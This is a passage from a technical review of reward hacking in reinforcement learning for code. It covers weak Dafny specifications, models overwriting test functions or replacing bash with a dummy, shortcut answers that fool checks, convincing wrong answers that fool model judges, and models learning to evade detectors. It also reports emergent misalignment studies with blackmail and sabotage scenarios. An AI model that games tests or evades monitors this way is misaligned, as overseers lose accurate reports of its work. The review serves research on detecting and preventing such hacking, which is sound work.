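Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Alongside the code, the programmer writes preconditions, which limit the allowed inputs, and postconditions, which describe what must be true of the output. Dafny turns the code and conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic prover. If the prover succeeds, the postconditions hold for every allowed input, including ones nobody thought to test.

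The programmer usually has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, before Dafny can verify a loop. Suppose a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the postcondition is that the total equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The invariant is that the total after *i* passes is *i*(*i* + 1)/2. Without it, Dafny may reject a correct program, so a verifier used as a reward can produce many false negatives.

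False positives come from the specification. This one requires a sorting method to return its output in ascending order:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  ys := [];
}
```

The postcondition applies to every pair of positions in the output. An empty list has no pairs, so Dafny accepts a program that discards its input and returns an empty list. The table shows what is needed to close this loophole.

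| Postconditions | A wrong result they still allow for [2, 1, 1] |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | [] |
| Ascending order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Ascending order, same length, same distinct values | [1, 2, 2] |
| Ascending order, same values the same number of times | None |

A faulty precondition can be just as damaging. *VerusEval* (2026) notes that if no input can satisfy the precondition, every program meets the specification.

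Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give a precise test for this kind of weakness. Let *A*(*x*) be the set of outputs that the postconditions allow for input *x*. Then

$$\text{strong: } |A(x)| = 1 \text{ for every allowed } x, \qquad \text{weak: } |A(x)| > 1 \text{ for some allowed } x$$

To prove a specification strong, their tool calls the method twice on the same input and has Dafny prove from the postconditions alone that the results are equal. To prove it weak, the tool modifies the program until it finds a version that still verifies but returns something different. One task was to find the fewest rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition required only a non-negative answer, so a program that always returned 0 verified, although the original program returned 462 on one input.

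Silva and colleagues found that 3,323 of 3,910 specifications were weak. This overstates how common weak specifications are, because most came from a benchmark whose creators had a language model write one strong and one deliberately weak specification per problem. More worryingly, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in that benchmark's single-method files were actually weak. Human labels on another benchmark were much more accurate, with 19 of 185 "strong" labels wrong.

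A weak specification is sometimes appropriate, because some tasks have several right answers. A strong specification can still be wrong, for example if it requires ascending order when the user wanted descending.

### Specification hacking

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. Each prompt supplied the specification, and the model wrote the body. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled without verifying, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the specification or switched off the verifier also received 0.

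The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. The thesis's abstract reports this as "verified reward" rising from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the average includes the 0.1 credits for programs that compiled but failed verification. The share of programs that verified at the peak was therefore between 53.4%, if all the failed programs compiled, and 58.1%, if none did.

Tan then examined the outputs logged for five held-out problems. On one, the only postcondition was that the result be non-negative, and the model returned 0. On another, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer. With the preconditions left out, the program looks like this:

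```dafny
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int {
  a * b - a - b + 1
}

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but they need different repairs. A stronger postcondition would reject the constant 0 but not the program that calls the helper, because that program is correct on every input. By calling the helper, the model earned full reward without having to work out the algorithm. Marking the helper as "ghost" in Dafny would make it unavailable to executable code, but the model could still copy the formula.

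The outputs also became shorter and more alike during training. Tan reports that some converged on templates that compiled but did not verify, which earned the 0.1 credit. Five problems are too few to show how much of the overall gain came from any of this.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider set of 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, on how well the specification matched the request, and on how much of the solution it revealed. The 1,149 tasks that passed were much harder to learn from, with held-out reward rising from 0.003 to 0.247, then falling to 0.097 by the end of training. Removing loopholes probably contributed to the lower reward, but the filter also removed easy tasks.

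A later run used a 30-billion-parameter model and allowed four attempts per problem, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of problems it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The abstract compares the 31.1% with the smaller model's 9.7%, but the 9.7% was an average reward for a single attempt, so the comparison is weak evidence of the value of feedback. In the validation logs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt, so the model had mostly learned to write better first attempts rather than to repair failed proofs.

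### Partial credit for partial proofs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, address the sparse reward by giving credit for each part of a proof. Before the model starts, they count how many proof obligations of each kind the task contains, such as postconditions or checks that array positions exist. If *N*<sub>c</sub> is the number of kind *c*, *e*<sub>c</sub> the number that fail and *w*<sub>c</sub> a weight, the partial credit is

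$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\ N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

Fixing the counts in advance stops the model from earning credit for easy obligations it invents. A complete, honest proof earns a bonus of 2 points. A model that changes the specification loses the bonus and 1 more point. Using a command that makes Dafny assume what it should prove deducts 3 points. An honest partial proof therefore always scores at least as high as either form of cheating.

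Partial credit can still reward a useless program. One task is to return the first position of a number in an array, or the array's length if the number is absent. It has three postconditions: the result is in range, any position returned contains the number, and no earlier position contains it. A program that immediately returns the array's length satisfies the first two without reading any of the array's elements.

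The partial credit helped greatly on coding tasks. A 35-billion-parameter model produced verified solutions to 66.1% of held-out tasks before training, 71.0% after training with an all-or-nothing reward, and 93.5% after training with partial credit. Ma and colleagues used the held-out tasks to choose the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates the scores but is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap. On a separate task, adding proof annotations to correct code, the gap between the two rewards was only 1.5 points.

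These percentages count any program that meets its specification, even if the specification is weak. The proof may also be about something other than the software people will run. In another experiment, the model had to fix a bug in a real Python project and verify a separate, simplified program that captured the required behaviour. It fully verified that program in 88.1% of cases, but only 72.5% of its fixes passed the project's hidden tests.

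### When the model writes the specification

The risk is greater if the model writes its own specification, because it can choose one that is easy to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny programs that are then translated into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the model's programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answers were right.

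Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may explain many of these failures, though errors in the tests or in translating Dafny into Rust could also contribute.

Some faulty specifications look plausible. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), one problem required the two numbers in each pair to have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that only ruled out pairs in which both numbers were even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6. Another model wrote a specification so strict that it rejected correct solutions. *Verus-SpecGym* only evaluated these models, but training a model against such specifications could reinforce the same mistakes.

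### Renaming the parts of a task

Altering the task avoids the need for a complete specification. The idea is to make a change that shouldn't affect a genuine solution and check whether the answer still works. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did this with logic puzzles about trains. The model sees facts about each train and which ones travel east, and must write a general rule that explains the pattern. In a small example, train0 pulls a red car called car0 and goes east, while train1 pulls a blue one called car1 and goes west. Here are two possible answers:

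```prolog
% a rule: a train goes east if it has a red car
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

% a shortcut: list the trains that go east
eastbound(train0).
```

A check on the original trains accepts both the rule and the list. Helff and colleagues then rename the trains and cars, so that train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, but keep the colours the same. The rule still works, but the list fails because it refers to a train by its old name. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

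| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B and 7B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral 3 models | 0 |

Helff and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. Both Olmo 3 models had such training and took no shortcuts, and GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts found. The researchers also had to make assumptions about how OpenAI trained its models.

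Shortcuts are more clearly linked to difficulty, since over 90% of them came from the harder half of the puzzles. This fits the earlier calculation, where an exploit gains more under GRPO when honest attempts usually fail.

Some shortcuts looked like rules. GPT-5 wrote one that sends a train east if it has car0_1 or any of several other cars listed by name. Renaming the cars exposes the shortcut. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule, so the model listed cases in that format.

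They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renamed check. For the copy trained on the original check, the two scores were similar until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy trained on the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

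The gap is large and the runs differed only in the reward, so even one run of each kind is good evidence that the flawed check caused the shortcuts. The small gap under the renamed check shows that listing cases no longer earned reward, but doesn't by itself show that the model became better at finding rules.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. In the earlier grocery example, giving every customer a new ID would break the query that hard-codes IDs 17, 42 and 88. But `SELECT 10` would still match, and so would the query that counts orders instead of customers, because renaming doesn't change either count. Catching those two queries requires new rows, as in Rai and colleagues' hidden copies. In the train puzzles, a model could also pass a renaming check by describing each eastbound train by its colours and lengths. Only new trains would show that it had memorised the examples.

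### Using a model as the judge

A model judge that reads the code can detect problems that tests cannot, such as a compiler that only looks up stored outputs or a program that ignores a requirement the tests never check. Developers also use judges to repair test suites and flag suspected hacks. But when the judge's verdict is the whole reward, training pushes the code-writing model much harder to exploit the judge's mistakes.

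The pressure is greatest when the judge has no reference answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school maths questions and judge its own answers. Each of two training rounds favoured the answers the judge had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning while it answered, which kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to assess.

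Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%, so the wrong answers had become more convincing to the judge. This inflation in acceptance disappeared when Zhou rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because only wrong answers can be false positives. At 20% accuracy, the judge can overstate success by up to 80 points, and the measured gap was 74. With extended reasoning on, the model started at 84% accuracy, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was 9. A judge is therefore most dangerous as a reward on problems the model usually gets wrong.

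Adding judges helped less than one might expect. Zhou showed the answers to models from three families and accepted an answer only if all three approved. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, although the model had trained against only one of the three judges. When Zhou used such a panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

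When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2%. Zhou then trained with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only a match. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

The fix depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. The judge got 93% of these questions right when it worked through them, so it was in effect producing a fairly reliable answer key. The model got 20% right without extended reasoning. Accuracy stayed flat under this reward too, but even rewarding the true answers raised it by only about three points, so the experiment had little chance of showing a benefit.

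Programs are harder to judge this way because two correct ones can look very different. Zhou tested this without training, by having a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and selecting one that the judge accepted. With the same model as judge, the selected programs passed hidden tests 29% of the time, only slightly more than the 27% for a single attempt. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points. Making the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

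*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) had more success. It trained a small Qwen3 model with a judge that needs no reference answer. The judge's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often answers are correct. The model gained 4.65 points on MATH-500, and the gap between reward and accuracy remained stable. On problems that the model mostly failed at first, training with this judge still worked less well than training with an answer key.

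*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains the judge, alongside the model, to estimate how likely it is that an answer came from a set of reference answers. This reward matched or beat ordinary verifiable rewards on arithmetic, code and chemistry, and it was important to keep updating the judge. Zhou's results are a strong reason not to train on a fixed judge's opinion of answers to problems it can't solve itself, but they don't show that every judge fails as a reward.

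### What each method would catch

The sorting task shows how the methods differ. Suppose the specification requires both ascending order and the right values, and the expected outputs for the altered inputs come from that specification.

| Program | Proof | Altered inputs | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the stored answer to a test | Rejects | Reject, if the correct output changes | Probably rejects |
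| Loses repeated values | Rejects | Reject only if an input contains repeats | May miss the error |
| Sorts in ascending order when the user wanted descending | Accepts | Accept | Can reject, if it sees the user's request |
| Correct, but lacks a needed loop invariant | Rejects | Accept | Probably accepts |

A formal proof covers every allowed input, not just the tested ones, but it can't show that the specification matches the request. Altered inputs are easier to produce than proofs and expose programs that depend on the original examples, but they miss bugs that no alteration triggers. A model judge can compare the program with the request, but its approval doesn't guarantee that the program is correct, and it may be misled by convincing mistakes.

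Having the judge review specifications before training, as Tan did, is safer because the model in training can't learn to influence those verdicts. The judge can still be wrong, and Silva and colleagues found many weak specifications written by a model that had been told to write strong ones. Their checks can find specifications that allow several outputs, but people or a judge must still decide whether that freedom is intended and whether the remaining specifications describe the right task.

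## Can hacking be suppressed during training without repairing the reward?

Proofs, altered tasks and judges are all meant to make the check more accurate, but some loopholes are unknown and others are impractical to close. A designer can instead leave the loophole open and reduce what the model gains by exploiting it. If a detector can flag suspicious outputs, the designer can lower their reward or discard them during training. Other methods change the training prompt or act on the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

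### Penalties and discards in a group of eight

The group again has two correct programs, five failures and one wrong program that passes, but here the wrong program passes by overwriting the tests. The table shows the advantages under GRPO if a detector flags it. In the last row, the mean and standard deviation come from the other seven programs.

| Treatment of the hack | Each correct program | The hack | Each failure |
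|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Subtract half a point | +1.60 | +0.44 | −0.73 |
| Subtract one point | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Subtract two points | +1.46 | −1.88 | −0.21 |
| Discard | +1.58 | none | −0.63 |

Subtracting half a point from the hack's reward still leaves it with a positive advantage, so training continues to reinforce it. Subtracting a full point has the same effect as adding a test that catches the hack. A larger penalty discourages the hack much more strongly, but it gives the correct programs less credit and barely discourages ordinary failures.

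The size of the penalty matters even more when no program is correct. With one hack and seven failures, a half-point penalty has no effect, because GRPO rescales the rewards and the hack's advantage is still +2.65. A one-point penalty or discarding the hack makes all remaining rewards equal, so there is no update. A two-point penalty gives the hack an advantage of −2.65 and each failure +0.38, which reinforces programs that don't work.

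Real detectors miss some hacks, and penalising the ones they catch can then work better than discarding them. Suppose a group has two hacks and six failures, and the detector catches one hack. Without a detector, each hack would get an advantage of +1.73. Discarding the caught hack raises the other's advantage to +2.45. A two-point penalty gives the caught hack −2.00 and the other +2.00, so the updates roughly cancel if the hacks are similar. Discarding does less harm when the detector flags a correct program by mistake. If it flags one of two correct programs in a group of eight, discarding that program only loses an example, while a two-point penalty gives it −2.00.

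The average rewards show when a penalty is large enough. Suppose hacks always pass and honest attempts pass with probability *p*. The detector flags a share *d* of hacks and a share *f* of honest attempts, and each flagged output loses *w* times the reward for passing. A hack then earns 1 − *wd* on average and an honest attempt earns *p* − *wf*, so honest work pays more when

$$w(d - f) > 1 - p$$

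The difference *d* − *f* is Youden's index for the detector. If the penalty equals the reward for passing and the detector is right 90% of the time on both hacked and honest outputs, hacking earns less reward on average than an honest attempt only on problems the model solves more than 20% of the time. With a detector that is right 70% of the time, this threshold rises to 60%.

Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 points in Countdown-Code, where the environment identifies every hack. They used the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which otherwise hacked nearly every problem. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, though larger ones worked better, and the true success rate recovered. By the formula, honest attempts earn more reward than hacks once the model solves 75%, 50% or 25% of problems under the three penalties, respectively. This model reached about 78%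 after clean fine-tuning, so even the smallest penalty could have been enough. The effect carried over to ordinary coding problems, where larger penalties cut the share of exploits among passing HumanEval solutions from 38% to 15%.

### How well can a detector find hacks?

Most environments can't identify hacks exactly, so the detector is often another language model. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested such detectors in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, using 517 records of coding agents at work, 268 of which contain a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The 54 types of hack include changed tests, abused debugging tools and code that games a quality score.

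GPT-5.2, the best model tested, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged records one at a time and 63% when it compared several together. Macro F1 balances missed hacks against false alarms and averages the result over hacked and clean records. The paper also describes the 63% as the share of hacks found, which is a different measure. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of hacked and clean records, so judging records one at a time worked poorly.

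The models had more trouble detecting hacks that depend on the purpose of the task than hacks visible in the code's form. People handled both kinds well. GRPO already produces several outputs per problem, so a detector could easily compare them. But detection improved when the group contained more clean records, which suggests detection would get worse as hacking spreads. These records are synthetic, and newer models may do better.

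### Overwriting run_tests

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, compared penalties for detected hacks with changes to the training prompt. It trained Qwen3-4B in a coding environment where the model can overwrite the tests. The best interventions matched the task performance of models trained without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

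Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran a larger set of experiments with less encouraging results. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems, with 16 outputs per problem and ten seeds per setup. A program earns 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for compiling. The prompt names run_tests() as the function that will evaluate the solution, and if the model defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one.

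An output counts as a hack if it passes the model's own `run_tests` function but fails the real tests. A correct program that also overwrites `run_tests` counts as correct. Wong and colleagues classify a whole run as hacking if hacks outnumber correct programs at some point in training, or if correctness drops below half its starting level. Every run without a detector counted as hacking.

Wong and colleagues then subtracted reward whenever a detector flagged an output. One detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, trained on data from other tasks. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B, which was given a general description of reward hacking but not told about the loophole. With either detector, the model still hacked in most runs. With the judge, the trained model solved 12.7% of test problems, barely more than the roughly 12% it solved before training.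 They also found that optimising against a detector can teach a model to avoid detection.

A detector's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it would suppress hacking. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these suppressed hacking at least as well as the probe and the judge, even though the probe and the judge were no less accurate before training. This fits the earlier results on noisy checks, where random errors tended to average out and repeated ones did not. Wong and colleagues calculate that, with the 90% detector, a hack earns 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25 if the model solves 35% of problems. At the starting success rate of 20%, the same calculation gives 0.8 for both.

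More capable judges helped. Four judges scored about the same on a test before training, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge solved 19.4% of problems. Letting the judge reason first made Qwen3 235B more accurate late in training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more reliably, while light, infrequent ones did not reduce it at all. The strongest penalty was proportional to the detector's score, up to twice the reward for a correct program. But in 40% of runs, it left the model giving almost only wrong answers. Discarding outputs flagged by the judge brought no benefit, and when outputs flagged by the probe were discarded, the model still hacked in some runs.

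Wong and colleagues trained their most effective probe on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment. It suppressed hacking in reruns of those three and in runs with new seeds. But to build it, they had to let the model hack first and then label the results, which requires knowing what the hack is.

The improved settings also worked in a medical chat environment, where the loophole rewarded agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier questions reduced this behaviour to the level seen in training without the loophole, with no loss of performance. In a third environment, where the model earned reward by inventing biographical details, a probe cut hacking by only 9 points.

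### Giving the model problems it can solve

Making the training problems easier can reduce hacking without a detector. Wong and colleagues compared training sets on which the model initially solved 20% and 49% of problems. Without monitoring, all runs on the harder set hacked, compared with 60% on the easier one. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easier set, and models trained on it solved 4 percentage points more of the same test problems.

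*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) gives more direct evidence that hacking spreads when correct answers are scarce. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B on LeetCode problems and let the models rewrite the test function. Both models tried this within the first ten steps, but usually failed because their new tests contained cases that their own programs couldn't pass. The models then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25, when they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements. The pattern appeared with all five seeds.

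On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, though Llama still did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, without changing the problems. The tighter the limit, the sooner hacking returned. This is good evidence that the supply of rewarded honest solutions affects hacking, apart from any other differences between easy and hard problems. Using easier problems is only a partial solution because developers will eventually want to train on hard ones.

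### Changing the prompt

The easiest option is to tell the model not to hack. In the prompts for Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues told the model not to change the tests. Hacking fell faster than it did with penalties, but so did the true success rate. It fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder wording, about half the rate after clean fine-tuning.

Instructions also have a limited effect on models that have finished training. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), AI agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. An instruction to produce valid work reduced hacking by 6.2 percentage points on average, from a base rate above 50%. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacked 8.3 points more often with the instruction than without it.

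With inoculation prompting, developers instead use the prompt to tell the model to exploit the loophole during training, then remove that instruction afterwards. They hope the model will associate hacking with the instruction. Researchers also use the method to limit wider misbehaviour. In Countdown-Code, the method nearly eliminated hacking once the instruction was removed. However, the true success rate fell early in training and only partly recovered, so penalties preserved more of the model's ability.

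### Signals inside the model

Wu and Tang looked for a way to detect hacking from the model's activations without labelled examples of hacks. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences contrasting shortcuts with proper work in everyday situations, such as closing customer-support tickets without fixing the problem versus fixing it. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence gave them a "shortcut direction". The further an output's activations lie along this direction, the higher its shortcut score. A randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hack about 97% of the time.

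Their method, called Advantage Modification, lowers the reward *r* of outputs with high scores before GRPO calculates advantages. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which an output's score exceeds its group's average, and α the strength of the penalty. For outputs with *z* above zero, the two versions are

$$r_{\text{additive}} = r - \alpha z, \qquad r_{\text{multiplicative}} = r\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{-z}}\right)$$

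Outputs with *z* at or below zero keep their reward. The paper describes measuring activations at the last token of the prompt, but that would give every output in a group the same score and therefore no penalty. The experiments presumably used a token from the output instead.

A successful hack earns 3.5 points before the penalty, and a program that compiles but fails earns 0.5. The table shows what each hack would earn at α = 2, the value used in the main experiments, if all hacks in the group had the same score and all other outputs had the same lower score.

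| Hacks in a group of eight | *z* of each hack | Reward, additive | Reward, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −1.79 | −3.04 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 2.74 | −0.65 |

The additive penalty shrinks as hacks become more common, because a typical hack is then close to the group's average. With four hacks in the group, each already gets a higher reward than an honest failure. The multiplicative version avoids this problem only because α is large. At α = 2, the bracket is never positive for an output with an above-average score, so its reward falls to zero or below. At α = 1, a hack keeps up to half its reward. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when Wu and Tang raised α from 1 to 2.

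The next table compares the results after training. Wu and Tang measured hacking with write access to the tests and accuracy without it.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: LeetCode accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B: hacks | Llama 3.2 3B: LeetCode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
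| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Loophole closed | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative penalty worked best of the interventions, but only modestly better than the judge, and the table gives one figure per method without showing how much runs vary. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was asked only a general question about whether the output exploited the evaluator.

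Under the formula, a correct program with a slightly above-average score would also lose all its reward. Yet when Phi-4-mini was trained without the loophole, its accuracy was 15.0% with the multiplicative penalty and 15.2% without the penalty. Such a small difference is hard to explain unless correct programs usually have below-average scores.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's activations only as much as each case requires, instead of adding the same vector every time. They report large reductions in hacking with little loss of ability, including on tasks with tools and long contexts. Activation directions extracted from coding tasks also reduced hacking in other domains.

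### What remains after the hacking stops

A model can retain the ability to hack even when its hacking rate is low. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competition problems whose tests could be gamed by redefining equality, exiting early or altering the test report. Around step 180, when 40% of outputs were hacks, they copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward.

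One copy of the model switched to training on the full test suite, without the loopholes. Its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. Before and after the switch, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and why. It answered all three questions well for about 74% of the hacks before the switch and about 73% after. The model could therefore still recognise and explain hacks, but this ability is also useful for finding faulty tests, so it isn't direct evidence of a tendency to hack.

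However, hacking returned quickly when Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed tests after 80 steps on the full test suite. The hacking rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The model may have retained knowledge of how to hack, but the hacks that remained may also explain the faster return. At a hacking rate of 3%, a group of 16 outputs contains at least one hack 39% of the time, so training still has many hacks to reinforce.

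Closing only some of the loopholes did little once the model had learned to hack. When other copies of the model were trained with two of the three loopholes closed, hacking shifted to whichever one was still open, and after 60 steps that exploit accounted for 49–61% of all outputs.

Beigi and colleagues also removed the activation directions associated with judging correctness, predicting what the tests accept and reasoning about exploits. This cut hacking by 26 points and lowered coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%. But many former hacks became ordinary failures, and the researchers do not present it as a clean remedy.

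### Compared with closing the loophole

In Wu and Tang's experiments, closing the loophole left Phi-4-mini with a tenth as much hacking as the best intervention did, and with higher accuracy. They acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening in the model's representations. It is also likely to take less computation. Wong and colleagues generated 256 outputs per step for 400 steps, so a judge that checks each output must make about 102,000 assessments per run, while a protected test function only has to be set up once.

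Khalifa and colleagues correctly argue that a penalty can still require fewer resources than training on the true reward. In Countdown-Code, every hack involves editing a file, so comparing the files with the originals detects it without solving the problem. But the same comparison would let the designer restore the original files before scoring, which removes the exploit instead of discouraging it. In general, a designer who can build a more reliable detector is closer to being able to repair the check.

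Penalties make more sense when the designer can't remove the opportunity to cheat. The Qwen Team, for example, used a monitor for software tasks that need a network connection. Wong and colleagues tested their monitors on loopholes they had planted, and still concluded that better monitoring "is not a substitute for careful environment design".

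## What do models carry over from training on hackable rewards?

Designers use penalties and detectors to stop hacking in the environment where a model trains. But a model that has learned to hack might also hack unfamiliar coding tasks, as the models trained on Countdown-Code did, or misbehave where there is no test to pass.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis, although nothing in the training data resembled this. The experiment didn't involve reward hacking, but researchers now use "emergent misalignment" for any case where narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour produces much broader bad behaviour.

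### From hacked tests to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, using coding environments from Anthropic's own training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Anthropic had great difficulty getting its model Claude to discover hacks unaided. The researchers therefore told the model about the hacks, either through hints in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents (machine-written articles and papers) about them.

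According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to hack also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Preventing the hacking, varied safety training and inoculation prompting all worked against this. The comparison with runs where hacking was impossible or unrewarding is important because reinforcement learning on code might have changed the models' behaviour even without hacks.

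Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, and the prompt described hacks such as exiting before the tests run. They then measured misbehaviour in three ways:

- The model learns that its company will soon install a monitor that can detect misalignment, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation.
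- The model works as a trading assistant and learns that its role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can fabricate the violation.
- An automated auditor called Petri puts the model through 101 scenarios, and a judge scores eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user.

Misbehaviour rose as models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models trained in a version of the environment without the loopholes also misbehaved less. With five runs per condition, this is good evidence that training on hacks can cause wider misbehaviour in this model, even without synthetic documents. However, the setting was artificial, because the prompt explained how to cheat and no correct program could earn the reward.

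Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix loopholes. The model came to speak well of hacking, even when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores were unexpectedly higher, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across the five runs without the documents. The documents had already made the model worse on the blackmail test before reinforcement learning, but the difference between the two groups remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that test.

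The researchers then wrote 19,000 documents linking reward hackers with consequentialist ethics, the view that an action's results decide whether it is right. Models that learned to hack after training on these documents gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions, while models that learned to hack without them didn't. So documents can influence what a model later learns from hacking. In experiments that plant knowledge this way, some of the misbehaviour beyond reward hacking may come from what the documents taught the model about hackers.

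### When models find the hacks themselves

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 without telling them that any hacks existed, and varied the environments so that memorising one trick wouldn't be enough. GPT-OSS partly got around this variation by replacing bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reported success.

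The models carried their hacking over, though inconsistently, to new environments, including coding problems with contradictory tests and a chess game in which they could cheat. They often tried the first exploit they thought of there and then stopped, even when a little more searching would have revealed one that worked.

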